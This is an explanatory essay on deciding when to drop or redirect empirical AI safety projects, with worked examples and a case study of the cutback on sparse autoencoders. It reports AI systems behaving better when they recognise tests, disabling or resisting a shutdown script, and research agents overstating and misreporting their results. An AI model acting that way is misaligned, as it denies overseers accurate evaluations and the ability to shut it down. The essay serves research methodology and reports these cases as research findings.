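# Deciding When to Drop or Redirect an Empirical AI Safety Project

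## What the advice to fail fast says, and the reasoning behind it

Failing fast in research means starting with the quick tests most likely to show that a direction will not work. Several AI safety mentors give this advice to people starting out, and they usually also suggest deciding in advance how long to spend on an idea and dropping it if it shows no promise by then. They reason that most directions go nowhere, and a researcher who takes four months to find that out could have spent the time on something better.

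An empirical safety project tries to answer a question about the safety of AI systems by running experiments on real models. Ethan Perez, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, describes one in the interview *How I select alignment research projects*. Perez wanted to know whether language models would state a desire for power, or for other things their developers would not want, and testing this took many questions. Perez wrote some by hand and sent them to a contractor, whose workers wrote more, and each round took about a week. Perez then spent a weekend trying to have a language model write the questions instead, and by the end of it had hundreds of working tests.

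Perez's story illustrates most of the vocabulary. A *pivot* is a change of method, question or problem that keeps some of what the researcher has learned; Perez kept the question and changed the method. To *drop* (or kill) a project is to stop work on it and move the effort elsewhere. Perez did this too, leaving the main project after that weekend to work on the test questions, which had been a side project taking a fifth of Perez's time. A *time-box* is a period fixed in advance, at the end of which the researcher must decide whether to continue; the weekend was roughly one. The story doesn't include a *negative result*, which is an experiment that fails to show the hoped-for effect or shows that a simpler method does as well. The main project had been producing results, and Perez dropped it because the side project was better.

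### What Perez and Nanda recommend

The general advice comes from *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (Perez, 2024), a guide for collaborators that Perez has edited since publishing it. (Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make systems pursue the aims their developers intend.) The guide's central idea is to gain information as fast as possible. A single message to a chatbot can sometimes settle whether an idea is plausible, and Perez thinks that carefully choosing the quickest test can yield ten or more times as much information about what will work per unit of time.

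Perez also counts every experiment as a win if the researcher learns something about the problem, whether or not the experiment "worked". This is partly advice about morale, since someone who roots for each experiment will suffer through the many that fail, but it also makes it easier to leave a project. Once a project reaches diminishing returns, Perez considers it "totally fine and great" to switch, and warns that people in the middle of a project come to see it as the only possible direction. In the interview, Perez says people most often get stuck on a project that makes some progress, but not fast enough. There is always one more thing that might work, and continuing is better than doing nothing, so the researcher continues without asking what they could achieve in the same month on another project.

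Perez's advice has a limited scope. The guide's criteria for a successful researcher cover highly experimental work on language models and exclude interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Getting ideas to work quickly makes up 70% of those criteria and choosing the high-level direction 10%, though Perez would adjust the weights for a person's seniority and role. The guide treats project selection as an important but separate topic, which the interview discusses. Neither source gives a general deadline for dropping a project. The explicit two-week limit comes from a team at Google DeepMind, whose leader, Nanda, explains it in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

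Neel Nanda's general advice is older than that limit. *How I Think About My Research Process* (Nanda, 2025), which opened a series of posts in April 2025, divides a project into four stages: choosing a problem, exploring it, testing hypotheses about it, and writing up. The next post contains the advice to fail fast. Nanda considers weeks or months spent on a failed direction among the largest wastes of time in research, so he advises researchers to suppose that their direction is doomed and ask how to discover this as quickly as possible. They can look for a confident prediction that the hypothesis makes, or an assumption that must hold for the topic to be interesting, and test it with the quickest, roughest experiment available. Several rough tests from different angles are usually better than one careful test.

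The slogan tends to leave out Nanda's warning that switching has downsides, and that a researcher who switches constantly without exploring anything properly will learn nothing. Some people need to be told to move on sooner and others to stay put, and Nanda leaves readers to judge which they are. During exploration there may be no hypothesis to refute yet, and Nanda thinks junior researchers often get stuck because they believe they should have one. So three weeks without a finding at this stage is not evidence that the direction has failed, but if the researcher has also learned nothing in that time, they have reason to change something.

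Nanda drew on experience supervising more than 20 papers and wrote for people in mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. According to the post, the method has worked for Nanda and others, and Nanda hopes it carries over to any empirical science with short feedback loops. The two guides' agreement is more interesting because one leaves interpretability out and the other addresses it directly, but it is not quite independent, since both refer readers to "Research as a Stochastic Decision Process", a 2018 essay by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. MAIA, the AI alignment group at MIT, includes the essay on a course reading list with pieces by Perez and Nanda.

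### Which step to do first

When every part of a project must work, people tend to do the easy parts first, which Steinhardt considers a bad habit. Steinhardt used to do this, and would then reach the hard part, meet a fundamental obstacle, and have to scrap the whole plan, including the easy parts already finished. Starting with the hardest part is better but still not right, because "hard" conflates how likely a step is to fail with how long it takes. A step is worth doing early if it is likely to fail, since the researcher can then skip the steps after it. It is also worth doing early if it is short, since little work is lost when it fails.

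Both considerations fit into one ratio, (1 − p)/t, where p is the chance that a step succeeds and t is the time it takes. This is the chance of failure per unit of time, and the researcher should start with the step where it is highest.

Suppose step A takes 2 days and has a 0.5 chance of success, while step B takes 20 days and has a 0.8 chance. The ratio for A is 0.5/2 = 0.25 per day, and for B it is 0.2/20 = 0.01 per day, so A goes first. Four things can happen:

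| Outcome | Chance | Days spent, A first | Days spent, B first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both steps work | 0.4 | 22 | 22 |
| A works, B fails | 0.1 | 22 | 20 |
| A fails, B works | 0.4 | 2 | 22 |
| Both fail | 0.1 | 2 | 20 |
| **Average** | | **12** | **21.6** |

In either order, the chance of overall success is 0.4 and a successful project takes 22 days. The whole saving comes from projects that fail, because half of all attempts end after two days when A goes first.

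The value of those days depends on whether the researcher has something else to do. Suppose the researcher has a supply of projects just like this one and tries them in turn until one succeeds. This takes 2.5 attempts on average, so each success takes an average of 30 days with A first and 54 with B first. If there is no other project, failing early gives the researcher only free time.

The rule comes from comparing the average time each order takes. Doing A first takes t_A + p_A·t_B on average, because B is needed only if A works. Doing B first takes t_B + p_B·t_A. Doing A first is therefore faster on average exactly when (1 − p_A)/t_A is larger than (1 − p_B)/t_B. With more than two steps, the same comparison applies to any two neighbours, so swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order never increases the average time. Sorting all the steps by this ratio, highest first, therefore gives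 the best order.

Steinhardt presents this somewhat differently, comparing the expected time saved under each order, then moving to a second method because K tasks would require checking all K! possible orders. The sorting rule makes that second method unnecessary. *Time-critical testing and search problems* (Agnetis, Hermans and colleagues, 2021) recounts that three authors established the rule independently between 1960 and 1969, for the problem of testing a system that works only if all its components work. The researcher's project is such a system, and the aim is to minimize the expected time spent testing it.

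Steinhardt's second method is still useful because it makes a different assumption about failure. The calculation above assumes that the researcher learns a step has failed only at the end of it. The second method assumes that failure can show up at any moment, at a constant rate of ln(1/p)/t, where p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes. The two assumptions can lead to different orders. Suppose one task takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, and another takes four hours and has a 40% chance. If failure shows only at the end, the short task should go first, because that order saves 24 minutes on average, compared with 18 for starting with the long one. If failure can show up midway, the long task should go first, because its failure rate is slightly higher. Steinhardt expects that neither assumption is accurate, but when the ratios are this close, the order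 makes little difference.

Finding a quick way to test whether a step is feasible before carrying it out saves even more time. Steinhardt calls this de-risking. Someone who plans to prepare a large dataset and then train a model on it can first download a few thousand examples and look at them. In the example above, suppose a one-day pilot would show for certain whether B can work. Running A, then the pilot, then B reduces the average time from 12 days to 10.5, even though the pilot is extra work.

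Steinhardt reports making little progress for over a year before adopting this approach, and finishing a project every four months afterwards. This is one person's experience, and Steinhardt says other changes contributed. No data support the essay's estimate that sorting tasks by failure rate should improve efficiency two- or threefold. The algebra is sound, but its result holds only under certain assumptions.

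### What the rule assumes

The first assumption is that the researcher knows the probabilities and durations, which nobody does. Steinhardt sorts chances of success into rough buckets and, after practice, estimates times with an average error of about 30%. Such rough estimates are often good enough. In the example, A's chance of success would have to exceed 0.98 before it made sense to do B first.

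However, AI is quickly changing how long steps take. In *How LLMs could be used to make research better, rather than worse*, Raffel (2026) describes giving an AI model a set of experiments that would have taken Raffel or a student a day or two. The model wrote, debugged and launched them in fifteen minutes for less than a dollar. If an AI agent could cut step B from 20 days to half a day, B's ratio would rise to 0.4 and the order of the steps would flip. A plan that put the heavy engineering last because it was slow may now need reordering.

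The rule also requires the steps to be independent, so that success at one doesn't change the chance of success at the others. Research steps often share a hidden cause of failure, such as a model too weak to show the behaviour under study. In *Sequential testing problem*, a review of this literature, Ünlüyurt (2025) notes that without independence, finding the best order becomes NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently. Agnetis and colleagues note that arbitrary constraints on which steps must come before others also make the problem hard.

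The mathematics assumes that every test gives a clear and correct result, and this assumption does the most damage in practice. A machine learning experiment may show no effect because the idea is wrong or because the learning rate was. Steinhardt argues that a researcher who tries a broad approach once and fails has perhaps tested 0.1% of the ways to carry it out. The useful response is to ask why the attempt failed, since a good answer can rule out a whole family of attempts. A feeling that the approach will not work is not evidence enough to drop it, but it is a good reason to look for a proof that it cannot work.

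So the rule covers what to try first, and when to stop if a step has definitely failed. It doesn't cover the more common situation, in which a step has neither worked nor definitely failed. In that situation, time spent without a result is some evidence that the approach won't work. Suppose a researcher thinks an approach has a 50% chance of being workable, and that a workable approach would show an effect within two weeks 80% of the time. After two weeks with no effect, the chance that the approach is workable has fallen to one in six. Whether to spend another two weeks on it depends, again, on what else the researcher could be doing.

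### The swamp

A second source of the reasoning behind the advice is a set of lecture slides by Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist at Stanford, which a commenter recommended under Perez's guide. *Velocity in Research*, by Liu and Gillespie, adapts the slides for a Stanford course. In Bernstein's experience, nearly every project has a "swamp", a long stretch in which the model performs badly or the engineering keeps breaking and nothing visible gets done. Bernstein thinks people give up too soon at this stage, and that progress is a poor measure of how a researcher is doing. Bernstein prefers to judge by velocity, which the course version defines as how much the researcher has learned since the last meeting. A student who has tried many different ideas and seen them all fail has made little progress but has high velocity, and Bernstein is delighted with that result. The bad outcome is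 to persist with one approach without learning from it.

High velocity comes from picking one question for the week and faking everything that the answer does not require. Liu and Gillespie give the case of a team that wants to know whether feeding a model two frames from each video improves what it learns. Two weeks in, the team is still downloading videos. It should have changed the model first and fed it blank frames. (Blank frames cannot show whether the idea helps, of course, only whether the altered model trains at all.)

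This advice resembles Perez's and Nanda's, but Bernstein draws nearly the opposite lesson about leaving a project. Because velocity gets people out of swamps, Bernstein considers it dangerous to cut a project short. People typically pivot after about a week in the swamp, having convinced themselves that the project has a fatal flaw, but Bernstein says the next project will have a swamp too.

A commenter on Perez's guide disputes this for research on language models, arguing that the field moves so fast, and has left so many simple experiments undone, that a researcher there should rarely be in a swamp. In the commenter's view, being in one suggests that the easy gains on that problem are gone and that others are available elsewhere. This argument depends on the supply of good alternatives, which also determined the value of the saved days in the example, and it is open to the objection that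 the advice favours easy questions. Bernstein's own practice allows for dropping projects. The original *Velocity in Research* describes a hunch that social media feeds would improve if the software knew what each post was about. The team sketched a few versions, hired designers to mock them up, decided that the result was not exciting enough, and dropped the project for the time being.

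## How to set a time limit, test cheaply and decide

A researcher who decides what counts as failure only after seeing the results can nearly always find a reason to continue. Before starting, it helps to write down the goal, the proxy task, the baseline, the time limit, and the result that would end the work.

### What to write down first

The goal and the proxy task come from *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda's team at Google DeepMind published in December 2025. The goal should be an intermediate step toward advanced AI going well. Because it usually concerns future models, researchers can't test it directly, so they use a *proxy task*, a measurable task on today's models that stands in for the goal. The team judges a proxy task by asking whether success on it would persuade researchers that they were closer to the goal.

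One example is the problem of models that recognise a safety test and behave better during it. Anthropic's alignment tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become good at telling when it was being tested. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a *steering vector* (a direction in the model's internal activity) associated with recognising tests, misaligned behaviour appeared at a rate of about 8%. A project on this problem aims to stop future models from acting differently when tested, and its proxy task is to suppress that behaviour in a current model that has it.

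The *baseline* is the simpler existing method that a new one has to beat. For anyone starting on this problem today, the baseline would be that steering vector, which the researchers made from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders, a far more elaborate tool for splitting a model's internal activity into components, did not beat it.

The rule for ending the work should specify a numerical result and a date. In this example, the rate of misaligned behaviour would be a bad measure, because a researcher who adjusted the method until misbehaviour appeared might be causing it. A better rule would be to stop if, after two weeks, the new method is no better than the steering vector at suppressing signs of test recognition.

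In what the DeepMind team calls exploratory projects, the researcher follows curiosity in a setting likely to turn up something useful, and looks for a proxy task at the end. The task can be as simple as predicting that a certain change to the prompt will change what the model does. For people early in their careers, the team often recommends a compromise: pick a tentative proxy task, work on it for a few days, and then decide whether to keep it. Researchers who explore without a proxy task can still set a date for deciding in advance.

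### From chat messages to reinforcement learning

In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez lists versions of an idea for getting a model to do something, such as write test questions, in the order to try them. Perez would skip one only for a very strong reason.

1. Send 10 to 100 messages to several models in an ordinary chat window, rewriting the prompt to deal with the mistakes that come up.
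2. Add one to ten hand-picked examples of the desired output to the prompt.
3. Find a source of labelled examples and put as many as possible into the prompt.
4. Try best-of-N sampling, which means generating N answers and keeping the one that a scoring model rates highest. Perez considers an N of 8 acceptable and 100 great.
5. Try supervised fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples of correct output.
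6. As a last resort, use reinforcement learning, which trains the model to produce outputs that earn a high score. It takes longer, needs more computing power and requires more complicated code.

The steps of a plan are ordered by their chance of failure per day because every step has to work. Here one success is enough, so the best order starts with the highest chance of *success* per unit of time. A one-hour chat session with a 10% chance of settling the matter comes well before an 80-hour reinforcement learning project with a 60% chance.

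Trying the simpler methods first also prevents mistakes in the more demanding ones. Best-of-N sampling shows what high-scoring outputs look like without any training. If they look bad, the scoring is wrong, and reinforcement learning would have trained the model to produce more of them. However, an early failure is weaker evidence than an early success, because a model that can't do something when prompted may still learn it from fine-tuning.

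Perez offers the list only as an illustration for fields such as interpretability. Google DeepMind recommends a similar habit there: spend a few days on simple methods, such as prompting, steering and reading the model's written reasoning, before trying anything elaborate. The team did this when Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving maths problems in a computer terminal, sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The written reasoning suggested that the model was confused by two conflicting instructions. The team changed the prompt to make clear that shutdown took priority, the model complied every time, and the investigation ended there. (Palisade, another research group, later found that some Codex models occasionally resist even with the clearer prompt, so the explanation may not cover every model.)

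Perez also advises keeping frequently run experiments to about 16 hours, so the researcher can start one in the evening, read the results in the morning and build the next during the day. A smaller model, a shorter prompt, shorter outputs, or 1,000 test examples instead of the full set will usually bring a longer experiment within that limit. Perez would go down to 300 examples but probably no lower.

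A null result on a small test doesn't rule out a small improvement. If a method gets about half of 300 questions right, the 95% margin of error on its accuracy is roughly 6 percentage points either way. With 1,000 questions, it is about 3 points. A test on 300 questions can detect a large effect, but it can easily miss an improvement of 3 points.

### The two-week limit

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tries to find out in two weeks whether a direction is promising, and aims to drop it if there are no *signs of life*, meaning early, rough evidence that the idea may work. Researchers should stop at least once every few days to ask what the main idea is, whether they have found anything interesting, and which threads look most promising. When the time is up, they should do a final check, ideally with someone from outside the project.

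A researcher who reaches the deadline without a proxy task and still wants to continue may extend the work once, with a new time limit set in advance. The team sets these limits because people otherwise spend months on a direction that never produces results.

The team calls two weeks ambitious and doesn't present it as right for everyone. The right length depends on how long and expensive the experiments are and how many people work on them, and research on new model architectures needs more time. One way to adapt the limit is to count rounds of experiments. With overnight runs, two working weeks allow about ten rounds, enough to find a bug, fix it and try several variants. If each run takes three days, two weeks allow three or four rounds, and ten would take a month.

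The DeepMind team also accepts that some groups can relax the rule. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic is often among the first to study a new model's internals, where there is likely to be something to find. One of its projects, on the model's "Assistant" persona, ran for a month or two without a clear goal. The DeepMind team bases the two-week figure on its own experience and does not compare projects with different limits.

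### Why an experiment failed

Before deciding what a null result means for the idea, the researcher has to work out what caused it. The code may have a bug, the implementation may be too weak, the proxy task may not track the goal, or the idea may be false.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Bug | Run the same code on a case with a known answer, and read the raw outputs | The known answer doesn't appear |
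| Weak implementation | Vary the main settings, and try an easier version of the task | Performance changes a lot with the settings |
| Poor proxy task | Try different data, and score a method that already serves the goal | The established method also scores badly |
| False idea | Test the idea's predictions in several different ways | The predictions fail although the other checks pass |

The check for bugs comes first because a bug makes the other results meaningless. *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* gives a quick check for fine-tuning. A model that assigns equal probability to two answers has a loss (the measure of error that training reduces) of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. If the loss on test data never falls below that, the model has learned nothing useful for the test, and the researcher should suspect the code or the settings before the idea. Perez also recommends looking at accuracy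 alongside loss, since accuracy sometimes improves while the loss gets worse, and someone watching only the loss could abandon a method that was working.

Proxy tasks can make a method look better or worse than it is. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. It would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but fail on real strategic deception. A detector that picked up subtler signs might do worse on the same benchmark, so its developer might drop it.

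Even after all the checks, researchers can seldom be sure whether the idea itself is wrong. The commenter on Perez's guide who recommended Bernstein's slides argues that falsifying an abstract idea in deep learning is hard, perhaps impossible, and that one failed attempt teaches little that generalizes. The commenter would therefore try many distinct approaches, hoping to find one insight that does. If the commenter is right, a failed experiment is a win in Perez's sense only when the researcher finds out why it failed.

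### How much a blank result should count

Bayes' rule gives the chance that a direction is sound after a time-box with no signs of life:

P(sound | blank) = P(blank | sound) × P(sound) / P(blank)

Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of directions like this one are sound. Suppose also that 60% of sound directions show promising results within the time limit, and that 10% of unsound ones do too, through luck or error. Of 1,000 such directions, 300 are sound, and 120 of those show no promising results. Of the 700 unsound ones, 630 show none. So 120 of the 750 directions without promising results are sound, which means that the chance that a direction is sound falls from 30% to 16% if it shows none within the time limit.

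Now suppose the problem is slow, so that only 10% of sound directions and 5% of unsound ones show promising results within the time limit. Of 1,000 directions, 270 sound ones and 665 unsound ones would show no promising results, so getting none lowers the chance that a direction is sound only from 30% to 29%. The researcher has spent the same two weeks and learned almost nothing about whether to stop. A slow problem needs a longer limit or a different test, such as checking an intermediate prediction that a sound direction would confirm early.

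The decision also depends on what else the researcher could work on. A researcher whose project has a 16% chance of success should usually switch if an equally valuable direction needs the same resources and has a 30% chance. If the current project's chance is 29%, the blank result gives almost no reason to switch, and the code and knowledge the researcher already has may favour staying.

The same arithmetic helps explain the limit of one extension. With the first set of rates, a second blank result would lower the chance from 16% to about 8%. But this assumes the second period is an independent test. If the researcher repeats the same approach with the same undetected bug, the second blank result adds no information, so the extension is more useful if the researcher changes something.

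### The choices at the deadline

The researcher can continue, change the method, change the problem, or stop and write up what happened. The best reason to continue is early signs that the approach is working. Google DeepMind would also let someone continue if they still have ideas and consciously decide to. That condition is easy to meet, because people who are stuck can usually think of one more thing to try, so the limit on extensions matters most for them.

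Changing the method makes sense when the problem still looks important and the checks suggest the implementation is at fault. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang did this repeatedly in a project that the DeepMind team supervised. They wanted to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that appeared in every training example, without changing the data. They went through several datasets and several failed methods before finding that it worked to remove unwanted concepts from the model's internal activity during training. They kept the same goal and kind of proxy task throughout.

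The two-week rule doesn't limit how many methods a researcher may try on one problem, and a dozen methods at two weeks each would take nearly half a year. Anyone who expects to change methods could also set a time limit for the whole problem.

A researcher who can't find a proxy task after a real effort, or who has a better problem available, should change problems. Nanda treats this as ordinary, because most of the things a researcher could be doing will not be fruitful.

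A researcher who stops should usually write up the negative result, including what they tried, which checks they ran, and the smallest effect the tests could have detected. In *How I Think About My Research Process*, Nanda says that a blog post is enough, and that people often notice missing experiments only when they write. If a missing experiment needs little time or compute, the researcher can run it before closing the project.

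The write-up should also include what would reopen the question. For years, researchers discussed models that recognise tests, but before 2025 models showed little more than minor signs of doing so. Someone who stopped working on the problem in 2023 because there was no model to study it in could have written "reopen when a model changes its behaviour because it recognises a test", and known when to return.

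### When an AI agent runs the tests

AI agents make many of these trials less work, so a researcher can fit more of them into the same two weeks. But an agent's failure is weak evidence against an idea. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave 3,000 hours of GPU time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and asked them to invent a training technique that would beat a strong baseline. Human researchers had already found one, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, but neither AI model had seen their paper. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

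Claude Fable 5.1, a newer model that had probably seen the paper in training, tried to implement the human method but gave up after several negative experiments. The method does work, and GPT-6 Astra got the highest score of any agent by building on a partial version of it. A supervisor who saw only Fable 5.1's negative results might have dropped a good idea.

The positive results were unreliable too. Sol and Fable 5 both reran near-identical training runs, which can make a useless method look better by chance. Fable 5's write-up mentioned this only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention it. Both overstated how new their methods were.

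When an agent does the work, sound directions show signs of life less often, and unsound ones more often seem to show them. Suppose, again for illustration, that the rates are 20% for sound directions and 15% for unsound ones. By Bayes' rule, a blank result then lowers a 30% probability that the direction is sound only to 29%, and a positive result raises it only to 36%.

An agent can also stop too early and persist too long in the same project. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but both gave up their most ambitious targets within ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed its approach afterwards. They tested hypotheses on small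 hand-made or synthetic datasets and presented the negative results as real findings, although the tests were too weak to support them. Each agent spent less than half of its budget for model use.

The authors rejected both papers. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had done the work. But a run with a different model on one of the questions had nearly all the same faults.

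How much an agent's failure counts also depends on the agent. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had several models try to speed up the training of a small language model. The models differed greatly in which experiments they chose, how carefully they ran them, and how they interpreted noisy results. Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models would have a year ago, so any estimate of these rates will soon be out of date.

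The simplest way to measure an agent's reliability before trusting its verdict is to ask it to reproduce a known positive result with the same code and data. If it can't, its failure on a new idea is very little evidence against that idea. The researcher should also fix the number of runs in advance and read the log of every run, including any the write-up leaves out. The time this takes should come out of the same two weeks. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, from November 2026, people at AI companies still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, even where agents write the code and run the experiments.

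## Sparse autoencoders, a research direction cut back after negative results

In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which had taken up much of its time in 2024. The team published the experiment that prompted the decision and explained its reasons, and it later published its regrets about how it had measured progress.

### What SAEs were meant to do

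As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers first tried to interpret these one *neuron* at a time, where a neuron is a unit that outputs a single number. Many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In one image model, for example, the same neuron became active for cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons, so each neuron helps represent many concepts.

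An SAE is a second network that tries to undo this mixing. It approximates the activations x as a sum:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + a_M d_M

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction in the space of possible activations, and each a is the strength of that direction for the current input. M is very large (about 131,000 in some of DeepMind's SAEs), but for any one input nearly all the strengths are zero. Training reduces the error of the approximation while penalising the number of nonzero strengths. Researchers don't specify which concepts the SAE should find, but they hoped that each direction, or component, would stand for one concept that a person could recognise.

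If SAEs had worked as hoped, researchers could have translated any activation into readable concepts, which would have made many other interpretability problems far easier. The Google DeepMind team invested so heavily in SAEs for this reason. Its work included *Gemma Scope* (2024), an open collection of SAEs for the company's Gemma 2 models.

Nobody has a list of the concepts a model uses, so researchers couldn't check an SAE's components against one. They measured the approximation error instead, and counted a new design as progress if it had a lower error with the same number of active components. But nobody knew how low the error had to be. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that replacing one layer's activations with an SAE's approximation usually made a model predict text only about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing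 power. Nanda replied that this seemed true, but that the field didn't know how to evaluate SAEs and they might be useful anyway.

### The test on harmful requests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who ran the project, eventually looked for something useful that researchers could already do with SAEs. They wanted a task that had measurable results, mattered to other people and seemed to suit SAEs. They chose detecting harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, a chat model with nine billion parameters, and included prompts unlike any in the training data.

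The baseline was a *linear probe*, a classifier trained to detect one property from a weighted sum of a model's internal activations. For the SAE version, the team picked the few components that best separated harmful from harmless prompts and trained a classifier on those alone. They expected the linear probe to do better on familiar data but thought it might also learn accidental cues. A classifier limited to a few meaningful concepts, such as danger or violence, seemed more likely to work on unfamiliar prompts.

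The team used 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples of the same kind, and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples from different datasets. They disguised some harmful requests with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. They also put harmful-looking text inside innocent instructions, such as a request to count its words. Some of the jailbreaks and innocent instructions appeared only in the out-of-distribution set.

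The linear probe was nearly perfect. The chance that it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one was 1.0 on the training and validation sets and 0.999 out of distribution. A single SAE component couldn't fit the training data. About 20 components could, and they also did well on the validation set, but they were distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution prompts. This was the opposite of what the team had predicted.

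The team then checked whether its SAEs were at fault. The originals had been trained on general text, not on the model's own chat responses, so the team fine-tuned them on chat data and also trained new ones from scratch. Both approaches helped about equally, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap. The team also trained a linear probe on the SAE's approximation of the activations. With the original SAEs, this probe scored about 0.001 lower on the training set and 0.05 lower out of distribution than a probe on the real activations. The approximation was discarding information that mattered mostly for unfamiliar prompts.

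SAEs did help in one way, by revealing a flaw in the training data. One of the components that best separated the two training sets seemed to detect question marks. All the questions were in the harmless set, so a classifier could score well just by detecting question marks. The team removed such cues before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. Smith and colleagues think they could have found the cues by simpler means, given more time.

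### From one result to a decision

Smith and colleagues called the results disheartening but "not enough to pivot on their own". They could not tell why the SAEs had underperformed. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would perform poorly. The SAEs might also have failed to learn the right concepts, which better training could fix. Another possibility was that the SAEs' components represented accidental cues just as well as meaningful ones. In hindsight, the team was no longer sure that an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe at this task.

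Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, made the same point more forcefully. Marks argued that the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they use only a few concepts, which is not a claim about SAEs. Marks thought a fairer test would let a person inspect the components and exclude the irrelevant ones. Nanda replied that a slightly worse score would have been acceptable, but that such a large gap suggested the SAEs had not found the right concepts. Nanda also said the probing result was only one of several reasons for losing confidence in SAEs.

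Another reason was a larger study of probing. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) looked for conditions in which an ordinary probe is hard to train and an SAE might therefore help. They used 113 datasets covering varied tasks, such as guessing whether a headline had run on the front page. They tried training with as few as two examples, with very unequal numbers of positive and negative examples, and with up to half the labels flipped. They also tried testing on data from a different source than the training data.

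Their design measured what SAEs would add for someone who already had other tools. For each dataset, they trained five standard methods, chose the one that did best on validation data, and recorded its test score. Then they added SAE probes to the set of methods and repeated the process. They counted any improvement in the test score as the benefit of having SAEs. They found no consistent benefit in any of the four conditions.

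Several early successes disappeared when the researchers improved the baseline. Kantamneni and Engels (2025) describe one in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. Letting SAE probes use a whole passage raised their win rate from 2.2% to 19.6% against baselines that read only the last token (a word or part of one). When the baseline could use the whole passage too, the win rate fell to 8.7%. The researchers had wanted SAEs to win, and stopping at the first comparison would have given them a positive result to publish.

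The DeepMind team also cited negative results on steering and on *unlearning* (making a model lose particular knowledge). Most of the successes it knew of were in narrow or contrived settings, such as recognising whether a text was a regular expression (a pattern for searching text). The team reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat simpler methods.

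Several weak results can together justify a decision that one alone cannot, if they are independent. Suppose each negative result is twice as likely if SAEs are not a major advance as if they are. If we start with a 50% chance that they are, one negative result lowers that chance to 33%, and three independent ones lower it to 11%. The real results were not fully independent. Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both probing studies, which relied mainly on the Gemma Scope SAEs, so a fault in those SAEs could have affected both. But Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core results on a Llama model, and Apollo Research, a separate safety group, found that linear probes also beat SAE probes at detecting deception.

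The team decided to deprioritise basic SAE research "for the moment" but keep using SAEs as a tool. It moved on to other work, including comparing the internals of different models and studying models that reason at length. It would consider returning if it found a particularly important and tractable research direction, or if someone made significant progress on the main flaws of SAEs. It already found Matryoshka SAEs encouraging, because they reduced some of those flaws with a modest change to the training method.

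### Whether the cut was right, late or premature

By the team's own account, the cutback came late. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's researchers wrote that they had made significant tactical errors, and that they would have learned more, sooner, from proxy tasks than they did from measuring approximation error. In the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, the 2023 Anthropic paper that drew many researchers to SAEs, they had learned little about whether SAEs could make activations readable.

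The team could probably have run a version of the harmful-intent test in mid-2024, when the Gemma Scope SAEs came out. The two-week limit it later adopted would have allowed a rough attempt. But a quick test would have used the original SAEs, without the fine-tuning that closed half the gap, so it would have made SAEs look worse than they were. That result would have been a good reason to investigate further, but not to stop.

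The argument that the cut was premature is that SAEs can help when researchers don't know what to look for. Unlike a linear probe, an SAE doesn't need labelled examples of the property it detects. Researchers studying why models make things up came across SAE components that responded to people and things the model could recall facts about. Strengthening or weakening these components could make the model invent an answer or decline a question it could have answered. SAEs have also helped researchers uncover a goal that others had deliberately trained into a model.

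The DeepMind team accepted all this. It objected to how much effort the field was spending on SAEs, but continued to support them as a tool. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, from December 2025, presents SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models up to 27 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, from June 2026, still described SAEs as a valuable tool.

Results from a newer method suggest that the original aim was worth pursuing. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. AI agents using the method also beat baselines at investigating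 a deliberately misaligned model.

Kantamneni, whose earlier study had found little use for SAEs, was one of the lead authors. The new method is also trained to reduce approximation error, which can therefore be a good training objective even though it was a poor measure of SAEs' usefulness. The evidence supports cutting back work on improving SAEs while continuing to look for ways to read activations without labelled examples. Nobody knows what another year of intensive SAE research would have found.

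### The case for full understanding

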